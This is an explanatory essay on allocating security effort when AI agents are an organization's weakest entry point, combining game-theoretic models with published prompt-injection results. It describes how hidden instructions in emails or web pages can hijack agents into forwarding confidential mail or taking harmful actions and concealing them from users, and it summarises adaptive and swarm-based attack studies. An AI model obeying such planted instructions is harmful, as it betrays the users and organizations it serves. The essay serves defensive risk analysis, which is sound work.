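# Allocating defensive effort when AI agents are an organization's weakest link

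## What does it mean for an AI agent to be the weakest link?

In security, the weakest link is the most profitable way for an attacker to get into an organization. The usual candidates have long been staff who open malicious attachments, unpatched software, and suppliers with network access. Now that companies use AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act on systems for a user, those agents are candidates too. The economics of security, which analyzes defense in terms of costs, gains and other people's choices, can help a company decide how much to spend on protecting its agents and how much of that work to expect from others.

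An AI agent is usually built around a large language model, a program that continues text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists the other components as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning routines. A company may use an agent to sort support tickets and look up customers' accounts, watch an inbox, approve purchases or install software patches. The company gives the agent its own account or lends it the user's, and the systems behind that account accept the agent's requests as they would an employee's.

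An agent is vulnerable because its model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent fetches from outside as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), the same layers of the model process all of it, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, document or email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority, in that the outside source has no right to direct the agent but its text influences the agent anyway.

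David C's 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which an outsider types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection because they only predict the next token, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Training and filters make the attack harder but don't rule it out. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can misuse.

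### One email, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. The assistant can read the inbox, search old mail and send new mail. When it calls its reading tool, the software around the model pastes the text of a dozen messages below the employee's request. One message, from a stranger, contains an ordinary sales pitch followed by a paragraph in white letters on a white background. That paragraph asks the assistant to find certain confidential messages and forward them to an outside address.

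If the model treats the paragraph as more text to summarize, the attack fails. (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that an injection can be present without succeeding.) If the model takes the paragraph for a request, it writes calls to the search tool and then the sending tool, and the surrounding software carries out both. The mail server handles this as mail from a valid account. The employee gets the summary and has no reason to look further.

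The stranger needed only an agent that reads strangers' text and can send mail, not a password, a software flaw or a mistake by the employee. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) uses this arrangement as its baseline, in which a successful injection leads directly to the unauthorized action. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving forwarded messages and traces it to the same missing boundary between instructions and data.

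Kürtz (2026), in *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, describes planting text to manipulate an AI agent as social engineering, by analogy with a fraudster who talks a clerk into a transfer. Its success depends on the model and on how convincing the text is. The analogy is useful because it lets us compare agents and staff as entry points by how much effort an attacker needs to persuade them.

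### Attack cost and prize

Attack cost is what an attacker must expect to spend to get in through a given entry point. The prize is what he gains once he is in. If each attempt costs him *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and he can keep trying, he needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

attack cost = *k* / *p*, and profit = prize − *k* / *p*.

The table applies this to an imaginary company. All the figures are invented.

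| Entry point | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Attack cost | Prize | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat agent that only answers questions | $20 | 1 in 5 | $100 | $50 | −$50 |
| Email agent that can search and send | $20 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $30,000 | $28,000 |
| Employee, through a fraudulent message | $100 | 1 in 20 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $13,000 |
| Server, through a software flaw | $20,000 | 1 in 2 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |

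The email agent is the weakest link, even though it resists 99 attempts in 100. The chat agent errs twenty times as often and is by far the cheapest to fool, but thieves ignore it because it gives access to nothing worth $100. The server holds the largest prize but costs too much to attack first. A company that ranked its agents by error rate alone would spend its money protecting the chat agent instead.

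What an attacker can gain from an agent depends mostly on the agent's access. David C suggests judging the damage from an injection by the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. An attacker could do very little with the chat agent's tools, but with the email agent's tools they would have the whole mailbox and could send email from it.

An easy way in may thus go unused for years. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) asks why most internet users seem to come to no harm although their defenses are full of holes. It argues that someone who attacks people in bulk must make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts would yield.

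The formula assumes that failed attempts have no downside for attackers beyond the effort of making them. But David C expects attackers to need several tries to hone an injection, and failed tool calls along the way can expose them. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although attackers can improve their text between attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents do the rewriting and got past models that had looked robust on public tests.

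Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a contest in which the chance of a breach depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each side has a ratio, the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of winning. When the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter him. When the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make as much effort as he can and the attacker keeps attacking. An agent that strangers can email and that has access to a valuable account looks like the second case, because emails take so little effort to write. That is only what the model implies, and actual costs could put the agent in the first case.

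### Who sets these numbers

No single party controls a row of that table. The attacker chooses the row. The vendor, which trains or sells the model or agent, does most to determine how often an injection succeeds, through training and built-in filters. The customer, which runs the agent, largely determines the prize by deciding what the agent may access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell customers never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many of the uses that make an agent worth buying would not meet those conditions.

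Makers of connected tools also affect an agent's security. In one scenario from the same guidance, a company adds another firm's scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without checking the component's privileges. An attacker who compromises the component can use the agent to reach account functions, and from there move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Other organizations matter too, because their staff and agents write to the customer's agent. If one agent fully trusts another, whoever hijacks the trusted one can affect both.

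### Free-riding

When several parties share a defense, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. For example, two firms might run the same agent. Either can pay specialists $30,000 to test it, and the vendor fixes any flaws they find for both firms. Each round of testing saves each firm $20,000 in expected losses. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Firm A's first.

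| | Firm B tests | Firm B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | 10, 10 | −10, 20 |
| Firm A does not test | 20, −10 | 0, 0 |

If B tests, A earns 10 by testing and 20 by not testing. If B does not test, A loses 10 by testing and nothing by not testing. A therefore does better by not testing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so neither tests and both end up with 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only his own. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided that players may choose at random among their options. An equilibrium need not be the social optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff to all defenders. Here the social optimum is for both firms to test, which would give them a total of 20.

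The gap arises because a round of testing costs 30 and brings 40 to the pair but only 20 to the firm that pays. Varian writes the same thing in general form. A party *i* that puts in effort *x*ᵢ at unit cost *c*ᵢ, and values a working system at *v*ᵢ, receives

*P*(*F*) · *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *F* combines everyone's efforts and *P* is the resulting chance that the system holds. Each party weighs its cost against its own *v*, while the social optimum counts everybody's. How much this matters depends on *F*, the production function, and for some forms of it the shortfall disappears.

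Free-riding means spending less because others' spending protects you too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that this incentive can do harm whether or not anyone actually free-rides. In the table, nobody does, because neither firm contributes. Now suppose Firm A is much larger, so that each round of testing saves it 50 instead of 20. A will pay for a round whatever B does. B gains 20 from A's round and would lose 10 by paying for another, so it free-rides. Together, the firms would still be better off with a second round, which would cost 30 and save them 70 in total. In both cases, the agent stays easier to hijack than is best for the two firms combined.

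### Moving first

In the testing game, the firms choose without seeing each other's choice. Attack and defense rarely work that way, because a company sets up its agent first and strangers then write to it whenever they like. In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other sees that choice before responding. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a small example to show what the order of moves can change. The leader's payoff is listed first.

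| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower expects Up and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can publicly commit to Down before the follower moves, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 2. Announcing Down without being bound to it wouldn't work, because the leader would gain by switching back to Up and the follower knows it. The leader does even better by committing to choose at random, playing Down slightly more than half the time. Right is still the follower's best reply, and the leader's average payoff is close to 2.5.

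Police at Los Angeles airport have scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at random, on the assumption that attackers watch before they choose a target. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that, leaving aside ties in the attacker's preferences, a defender who commits to a strategy first never does worse than in an equilibrium where both sides move at once. This result depends on the defender knowing the attacker's options and goals. A company that installs a filter does not know which wordings will get past it, and an attacker who can study the filter may find one that the company never considered. So for AI agents, the advantage of committing first probably applies to rules the attacker cannot talk his way around, such as giving the agent an account that has no right to send mail.

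Korzhyk and colleagues also doubt that attackers always study the defenses before striking, since doing so costs money and some defenses are hard to see. For a large class of security games, they find that it hardly matters whether attackers do, because the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. This result no longer holds when an attacker can strike several targets together, as anyone who sends bulk email can.

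Suppose the imaginary company takes away its email agent's right to send mail, which cuts what an attacker could gain there from $30,000 to $5,000. The attacker's profit from the agent falls to $3,000, and the server becomes the weakest link at $20,000. Another dollar spent on the agent would not reduce what an attacker who watches the defenses can earn, and the server and the staff need money from the same finite budget. Improving the agent's resistance to injections is mainly up to the vendor, the scheduling component belongs to another firm, and the next malicious email may come from a partner whose own agent someone has hijacked. The company has to divide its budget so that the most profitable remaining attack earns as little as possible, while guessing how these other organizations will spend theirs.

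## Are AI agents the cheapest way in?

The imaginary company's email agent followed one injection in a hundred, which put its attack cost at $2,000. Measured rates for real models range from one attempt in a thousand to almost every scenario, and much of that variation comes from how the tester attacks. Replaying a list of old injections gives a much lower rate than letting people or AI models revise an injection until it works. So whether agents are the cheapest way in depends on which kind of test is closer to how a company's attackers work, and on what it would cost those attackers to fool an employee or break into a server instead.

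### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Early public tests such as AgentDojo, from 2024, used fixed attacks. Testers put a prepared injection into the text a tool returned and counted how often the agent obeyed it. Kurakin and colleagues write that by mid-2025 such attacks no longer succeeded on the newest models. Those results alone could have made the problem look nearly solved.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defense. Software revised the attacks in some tests, and more than 500 people in an online contest did so in others. Against these attacks,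 most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time.

Two of the twelve defenses simply add to the text the model reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted passages with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past them. An automated search that kept adapting got past both more than 95% of the time, and the human contestants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

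This shows that a determined attacker can succeed, but not how much the attack costs. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense holds at all. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of processors could break it in 24 hours. A thief would have to pay for those 24 hours of computing, and some thefts would not bring in enough to cover them.

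Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, come closer to estimating the cost of an attack. They ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email, and the contestant wrote part of the material it read. In most scenarios, the contestant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. The contestants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or once in 31 tries. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker needed an average of about 12 tries against Gemini and 200 against Claude.

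If each attempt takes two minutes, which is only a guess, 200 attempts take most of a working day, so attacking Opus 4.5 would cost a few hundred dollars of a skilled person's time. Real attackers would probably pay more, because the contestants could read the conversation up to the point of the injection and knew exactly which action to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for this reason. But the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas, as successes against every model kept coming at a roughly constant rate as attempts increased.

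The newest models do far better on the attacks saved from this contest. Fewer than 1% of them now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Kurakin and colleagues, who take this as a sign that human testing is close to its limit. Some of this is surely real progress, but the saved attacks are fixed, and the organizers gave participating vendors the attacks that had worked on their own models. A low success rate for the saved attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a new group of contestants would do against the same model.

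### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human contestants with AI agents. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the target has tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health records, and a user request that needs tools from only one. The injection is in the last tool result. An attack succeeds only if the target then calls a specific tool from the other field and fills in the details almost exactly as the attacker wanted.

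Sixteen attacking agents work on each scenario in eight teams of two. They share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far, and can query the target up to 320 times in total. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which every attack failed.

| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
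|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they offered almost no resistance even to the weaker attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted a copy of itself in two thirds of the scenarios. Using a stronger attacker mattered about as much as using a better target model. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an equally strong attacker in 73 scenarios and Argon in 34.

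Kurakin and colleagues give no dollar costs, but their counts set a ceiling on the number of queries per success. Against Argon, 13 scenarios fell within 150 queries, 21 more fell within 320, and the remaining 66 used up all 320 for nothing. That makes at most

13 × 150 + 21 × 320 + 66 × 320 = 29,790 queries

for 34 successes, or about 880 each. The same sum for Kimi K3 gives about 160. If a query cost ten cents with the attackers' own computing included (an assumption, and possibly a poor one), a hijacking would cost up to $88 against Argon and $16 against Kimi K3. Both figures are far below the $2,000 of the imaginary company's email agent.

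The attackers also got better with practice. In the main tests, they started with a fixed list of successful strategies. When Argon started with an empty list and added to it after each success, the number of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the attacks fell from 34 to 5. An attacker who has already broken fifty agents may therefore spend much less to break the next one, which matters a lot when many organizations run the same model.

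Several features of the test make hijacking look easier than it would be for a thief. The swarm could see how the target responded in the exact scenario it was attacking. A thief can practice on his own copy of a model, but he has to guess which tools a company's agent has and what else it will be reading. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the separate defenses Google puts around its Gemini models. They tried to provoke only harmless actions, to test whether a model keeps to its user's instructions separately from whether it recognizes danger. A thief who wants a bank transfer has to get the model to abandon its user's instructions and also to miss or ignore the danger.

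A smaller experiment came closer to real conditions. The swarm used GLM-5.3 as the attacker, had 25 queries, pursued openly malicious goals and faced Google's defenses. It broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The same attacker had broken the same model in about nine out of ten scenarios when it had 150 queries and no such defenses. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to the defenses alone.

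A thief may not have an attacker as good as Argon either. Kurakin and colleagues ran their Gemini models without the safety classifiers, which might block an outsider from using the models this way. A thief could run the open-weight models on his own machines, but they did poorly against Argon, the strongest target, which resisted them in about 97% of scenarios or more over the course of 150 queries. That protection will last only until someone releases an open-weight model as skilled as Argon is now.

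### What vendors report

Vendors publish some injection success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Gray Swan, which hosted the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, tested the model on 1,804 attacks saved from its competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other vendor, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

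Attackers' success depended heavily on the kind of work the agent was doing. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it was controlling a computer through the screen, in 0.3% when it was writing code, and in none when it was calling tools such as an email service. The ranking was different in the earlier contest, where tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model but one. Attackers in that contest succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool use, 3.1% on screen control and 2.5% on coding.

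These numbers also go out of date quickly. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 newer attacks to the set it reports on.

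Anthropic warns in the card that fixed lists give a false sense of security, and it had Gray Swan run an adaptive attacker against its coding agents too. Gray Swan trained the attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against the new models. The probes in the table separately inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All four models used extended reasoning.

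| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Only 0.3% of attackers succeeded against the model in the coding part of the fixed test, but in this test attacks on the same model succeeded in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same vendor, resisted attacks much better, which is a reason not to assume that the newest and most expensive model makes the safest agent. Anthropic says the test deliberately favors the attacker, partly because outsiders do not know a company's setup in advance.

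The table also shows that a model's attack success rate varies by task. If every scenario had carried the same 2.05% risk per attempt, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 with probes. The attacks broke only 18, some of them easily, and the other 22 withstood every attempt. The *p* in the attack-cost formula therefore depends on both the agent and its task, and a company that uses its model's average may greatly overestimate or underestimate its risk.

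Vendors are even harder to compare because they test different things. VentureBeat compared their safety documents from earlier in 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested injections in four kinds of work, while OpenAI had tested only connections to outside services, using known attacks. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, although it has since reported one for Gemini 4 Argon. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.6 did well against injections typed straight into a chat but worse against those arriving through tools and outside content, which are the kind that matters for an agent reading strangers' email.

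In the best published result, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios while working as a browser agent inside Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's account of the July card. The test covered the finished product rather than the model alone.

### Employees and servers

Whether AI agents are the cheapest way in depends on the alternatives, and attackers' choices give some idea of how those rank. Verizon's 2026 annual breach report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, and through stolen credentials in 13%, according to Security Point Break (2026). Software flaws were the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. The share for stolen credentials fell partly because Verizon now counts pretexting, where a fraudster poses as someone the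 victim trusts, separately.

These shares don't measure what each kind of attack costs. Software flaws may lead because one exploit works on thousands of machines whose owners are slow to install the patch, so the cost per victim is low. The imaginary company's server would have to be well maintained to cost $40,000 to attack. The figures cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), when far fewer companies had given agents access to anything valuable. They therefore don't show that attackers tried agents and found them too hard, or whether agents are the cheapest way in as of 2026.

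A study published in 2025 directly measured how often a single phishing message works on employees. Over eight months, researchers at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,000 employees. Between about 2% and 31% of recipients clicked the link, depending on the message. Training lowered the share who fell for a message by less than two percentage points.

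One message to one employee is thus far more likely to get a response than one injection aimed at Fable 5.1, and more likely than most attempts in the human contest. But after a click, the thief still has to get a password out of the employee, and perhaps a second login code, whereas an agent that obeys an injection has already carried out the theft. The thief can also test injections on an AI model in private as often as he likes and send only one that worked, but he can't rehearse on the accounts department, where an employee who notices something odd may warn the others.

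### Attacks outside the laboratory

To see what attackers were doing outside of tests, Google researchers looked for prompt injections on the open web and published their findings in April 2026. They searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. Gemini then judged which passages were out of place on the page, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

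Most of the raw matches came from articles about prompt injection. Among the real injections, many were pranks or came from site owners who wanted AI to include certain context in summaries, praise their business, or leave their pages alone. A small number aimed to steal data. Others told the reader's agent to delete every file on the machine, though Google thought these were too simple to succeed. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the total may still be small.

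The scan searched a public archive for the usual injection phrases, so it was bound to find crude attacks. Google acknowledges that it may have missed unusual wordings and that the archive leaves out most social media. An injection emailed to one company's purchasing agent would never reach the archive either. The scan is good evidence that criminals had not yet spread working injections across the web on a large scale, but it provides very little evidence about targeted attacks.

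Google gives two reasons for the low level of activity, which correspond roughly to attack cost and prize. Injections used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often could not carry out the attacker's orders reliably. Google expects both to change, since newer agents can do more and criminals have begun to automate their own work with agents. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported a sign of this change, that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into the material that agents read.

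Many of the best-known cases are demonstrations rather than breaches. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let one email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customer had been affected. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, with targets ranging from Anthropic's browser agent to the memory that agents keep between tasks. Such work proves that a way in exists, but a company can't learn from it how many criminals have found that way in worth using.

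In the Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025, thieves used an agent's credentials to get in. Drift was a sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. The thieves got into the systems of its maker, Salesloft, and stole Drift's access tokens, which let software into an account without a password. They used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. They didn't have to fool the agent, so its resistance to injection, which all the tests above try to measure, made no difference. How much they could take depended on the access customers had given the agent.

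### Which agents are the cheapest way in

An agent is probably the cheapest way in when it runs on an open-weight or older model, reads text from strangers, can reach something worth stealing, and has no further checks around it. By Kurakin and colleagues' counts, attacks on such a model succeed in nearly every scenario within a couple of hundred queries. A real attack that took ten times as many would still cost only hundreds of dollars at the same rough pricing, far less than a prize like the email agent's $30,000.

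The case is weakest for an agent that runs on one of the most resistant models, inside its vendor's own product, with a few narrow tools. An attacker with ordinary resources would do better to send phishing emails to staff or look for an unpatched server. Agents that write code or operate a computer through the screen fall in between. They have a lot of access, and in the most recent tests persistent attackers succeeded on some of their tasks but never on others. A company can find out whether its agent's tasks are vulnerable only by testing that agent on them.

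The evidence on money is the weakest. None of these tests recorded what a hijacking cost in dollars, and the human and automated attackers knew more about their targets than a stranger would. A stranger who had to discover an agent's tools by trial and error might pay several times as much, or might give up. Much also depends on what surrounds the model. Anthropic reports that adding the probes cut the number of coding scenarios in which attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded from 31 to 18. Attacking two customers who chose the same model can therefore cost very different amounts if one bought the vendor's finished product and the other built an agent on the bare model.

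## How does each party's effort add up to shared security?

How much security a vendor and its customer get for an agent depends on how their efforts combine. Varian takes three rules for combining efforts from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who compared them in 1983, and illustrates them with the walls of a city. Under total effort, the defense depends on all the stone the builders pile up together. Under weakest link, it depends on the lowest stretch of wall, where the enemy climbs over. Under best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

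In Varian's payoff, *P*(*F*) · *v* − *cx*, *F* is the sum of the parties' efforts, the lowest effort or the highest effort, depending on the rule. Each rule gives the parties different incentives to spend.

### One vendor and one customer

Suppose a vendor and a customer share the defense of one agent. A year without a breach is worth 10 to the vendor and 20 to the customer, and a unit of effort costs either of them 1. If one unit is $10,000, the customer has $200,000 at stake. The chance of getting through the year without a breach is

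*P* = 1 − e^(−*F*),

so each unit of combined effort removes about 63% of the risk that is left. One unit gives a 63% chance of no breach, two give 86% and three give 95%. The curve is invented, and real agents may follow a different one, but it has the properties Varian's results need: more effort always helps, and each unit helps less than the one before. It also treats attacks as a fixed hazard, like the weather, although real attackers respond to defenses.

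The table gives the results for each rule when both parties choose at once.

| Rule | Outcome | Vendor's effort | Customer's effort | Chance of no breach | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Equilibrium | 0 | 3.00 | 95% | 25.5 |
| Total effort | Social optimum | 0 | 3.40 | 96.7% | 25.6 |
| Weakest link | Best equilibrium | 2.30 | 2.30 | 90% | 22.4 |
| Weakest link | Worst equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
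| Weakest link | Social optimum | 2.71 | 2.71 | 93.3% | 22.6 |
| Best shot | Equilibrium, customer works | 0 | 3.00 | 95% | 25.5 |
| Best shot | Equilibrium, vendor works | 2.30 | 0 | 90% | 24.7 |
| Best shot | Social optimum | 0 | 3.40 | 96.7% | 25.6 |

### Total effort

When efforts add up, extra effort by either party raises *P* at the rate e^(−*F*). That increase is worth 20e^(−*F*) to the customer, which pays 1 per unit, so the customer keeps adding effort until e^(−*F*) falls to 1/20. The total is then ln 20, or about 3.00 units, and the chance of no breach is 95%. The vendor has half as much at stake and would stop at a total of ln 10, or about 2.30 units, which gives a 90% chance.

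If the vendor put in 2.30, the customer would add 0.7 to reach its own target. The total would be more than the vendor wants, so the vendor would cut back, the customer would make up the difference, and this would continue until the vendor did nothing. The customer therefore makes all the effort in the only equilibrium. Varian shows that under total effort, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost sets the level of security and everyone else free-rides. The parties can share the effort in equilibrium only if their ratios are equal.

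An extra unit of effort is worth 30e^(−*F*) to the two parties together, so the social optimum is ln 30, or 3.40 units, which gives 96.7% security. Moving from the equilibrium to the optimum takes 0.40 more units and brings the pair a benefit of 0.50. The customer's share of that benefit is only 0.33, less than the cost of the added effort, so it stops early. If both parties have equal costs, the total is the same whoever supplies the 3.40 units.

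Which party does the work makes a large difference when costs are unequal. If the vendor can do the same work for 0.6 per unit because its engineers know the model, its benefit-to-cost ratio is 10/0.6, or 16.7. That is still below the customer's 20, so the customer still does all the work and pays 3.00 for 95% security. Varian describes this as the wrong party exerting the effort. At the optimum, the vendor would do the work, and the pair would get 98% security for 2.35. The vendor takes over on its own only when its cost falls below 0.5 per unit.

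Vendors do train their models against injections, which seems to contradict the example, but a real vendor may have much more at stake in a robust model than any single customer does. It sells to many customers, and one successful attack on its model can lose it business with all of them. Under the same analysis, the vendor would then do the hardening and the customers would free-ride.

### Weakest link

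When security depends only on the lower of the two efforts, neither party gains by doing more than the other. Each matches the other's effort up to the level it would choose for itself, which is 2.30 for the vendor and 3.00 for the customer, so any equal pair of efforts from 0 to 2.30 is an equilibrium. If both choose 2.30, the chance of no breach is 90%, the vendor earns 6.7 and the customer earns 15.7. If both choose 0, a breach is certain. Both would be far better off at 2.30, but neither can get there alone, because one party's effort is wasted while the other's is zero.

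Varian expects the parties to settle on the highest of these equilibria because both prefer it. Hirshleifer (1985) picks the same point in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original article. The party that cares least then determines how secure everyone is. The customer would be willing to put in enough effort for 95%, but its extra 0.7 units would not improve security.

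Raising the joint effort beyond 2.30 helps the customer and hurts the vendor, until the customer reaches its own limit at 3.00. Hirshleifer compares this range to a contract curve, where one side can gain only at the other's expense. The social optimum lies within it. An extra unit of effort from both parties costs 2 and is worth 30e^(−*F*), so the best joint level is ln 15, or 2.71 each, which gives 93.3% security. Moving there from 2.30 raises the customer's payoff by 0.26 and lowers the vendor's by 0.07. The customer could compensate the vendor and still gain, but they cannot make that deal if they simply choose their efforts at the same time.

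Varian also proves that the best achievable security is always lower under weakest link than under total effort, because every party has to do the work instead of just one. In the example, the pair spends 5.42 to reach 93.3% security, but under total effort it could reach 96.7% by spending 3.40.

### Best shot

When only the highest effort counts, two parties have no reason to work at once. Varian's conference paper treats this case as equivalent to total effort, with the party that has the highest ratio of value to cost doing all the work. That is also an equilibrium in the example, where the customer does 3.00 units and the vendor does none but still gets the 95% protection.

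There is also a second equilibrium, in which the party with less at stake does all the work. Suppose the vendor does 2.30 units and the customer does nothing. The customer gets 90% security without any effort, which is worth 18 to it. Raising the chance to 95% would take 3.00 units of its own, because the vendor's effort wouldn't count toward them, and the extra five points are worth only 1. The vendor has no reason to stop either, since without its effort the agent would have no defense and the vendor's payoff would fall from 6.7 to 0. Under total effort this outcome would not be an equilibrium, because the customer could gain the same five points by adding only 0.7 units to the vendor's work.

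In this second equilibrium, the pair's combined payoff falls 0.9 short of the optimum, compared with 0.1 when the customer does the work. The equilibrium exists only if the parties' stakes are reasonably close. With the vendor's stake fixed at 10, a customer with stake *v* gains *v*/10 − 1 by doing the work itself and spends ln *v* on it. Once *v* passes about 49, the gain exceeds the spending, so the customer would not leave the job to this vendor.

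Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, prove a similar result for groups that compete for a prize, where each group's strength is the best effort any member makes. At most one member of each group works in any equilibrium. There is always an equilibrium in which the members who value the prize most do the work, but there can also be "perverse" ones in which they free-ride on someone who values it less, if the two values are close enough. Chowdhury and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which only the most motivated member contributes, including, by their account, the version Varian published as a book chapter in 2004.

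The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the parties will reach. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) describes tests with human players. When players moved one after another, their choices strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When they moved at the same time, they got only part of the way to the ideal outcome. A vendor and a customer who never discuss which checks each will do are closer to players moving at the same time, and under best shot each may assume that the other is doing the checking.

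### More parties

An agent's security often depends on more than two parties, including toolmakers, business partners and other customers of the same vendor. Varian's results for larger groups differ sharply between the rules. If identical customers each have 20 at stake and a unit cost of 1, their combined equilibrium spending under total effort is 3.00 units however many join, so security stays at 95%. But the optimal level of security rises with each additional customer, because they all benefit from the same defense. It is 99.5% for ten customers and 99.95% for a hundred, so the shortfall grows with the group.

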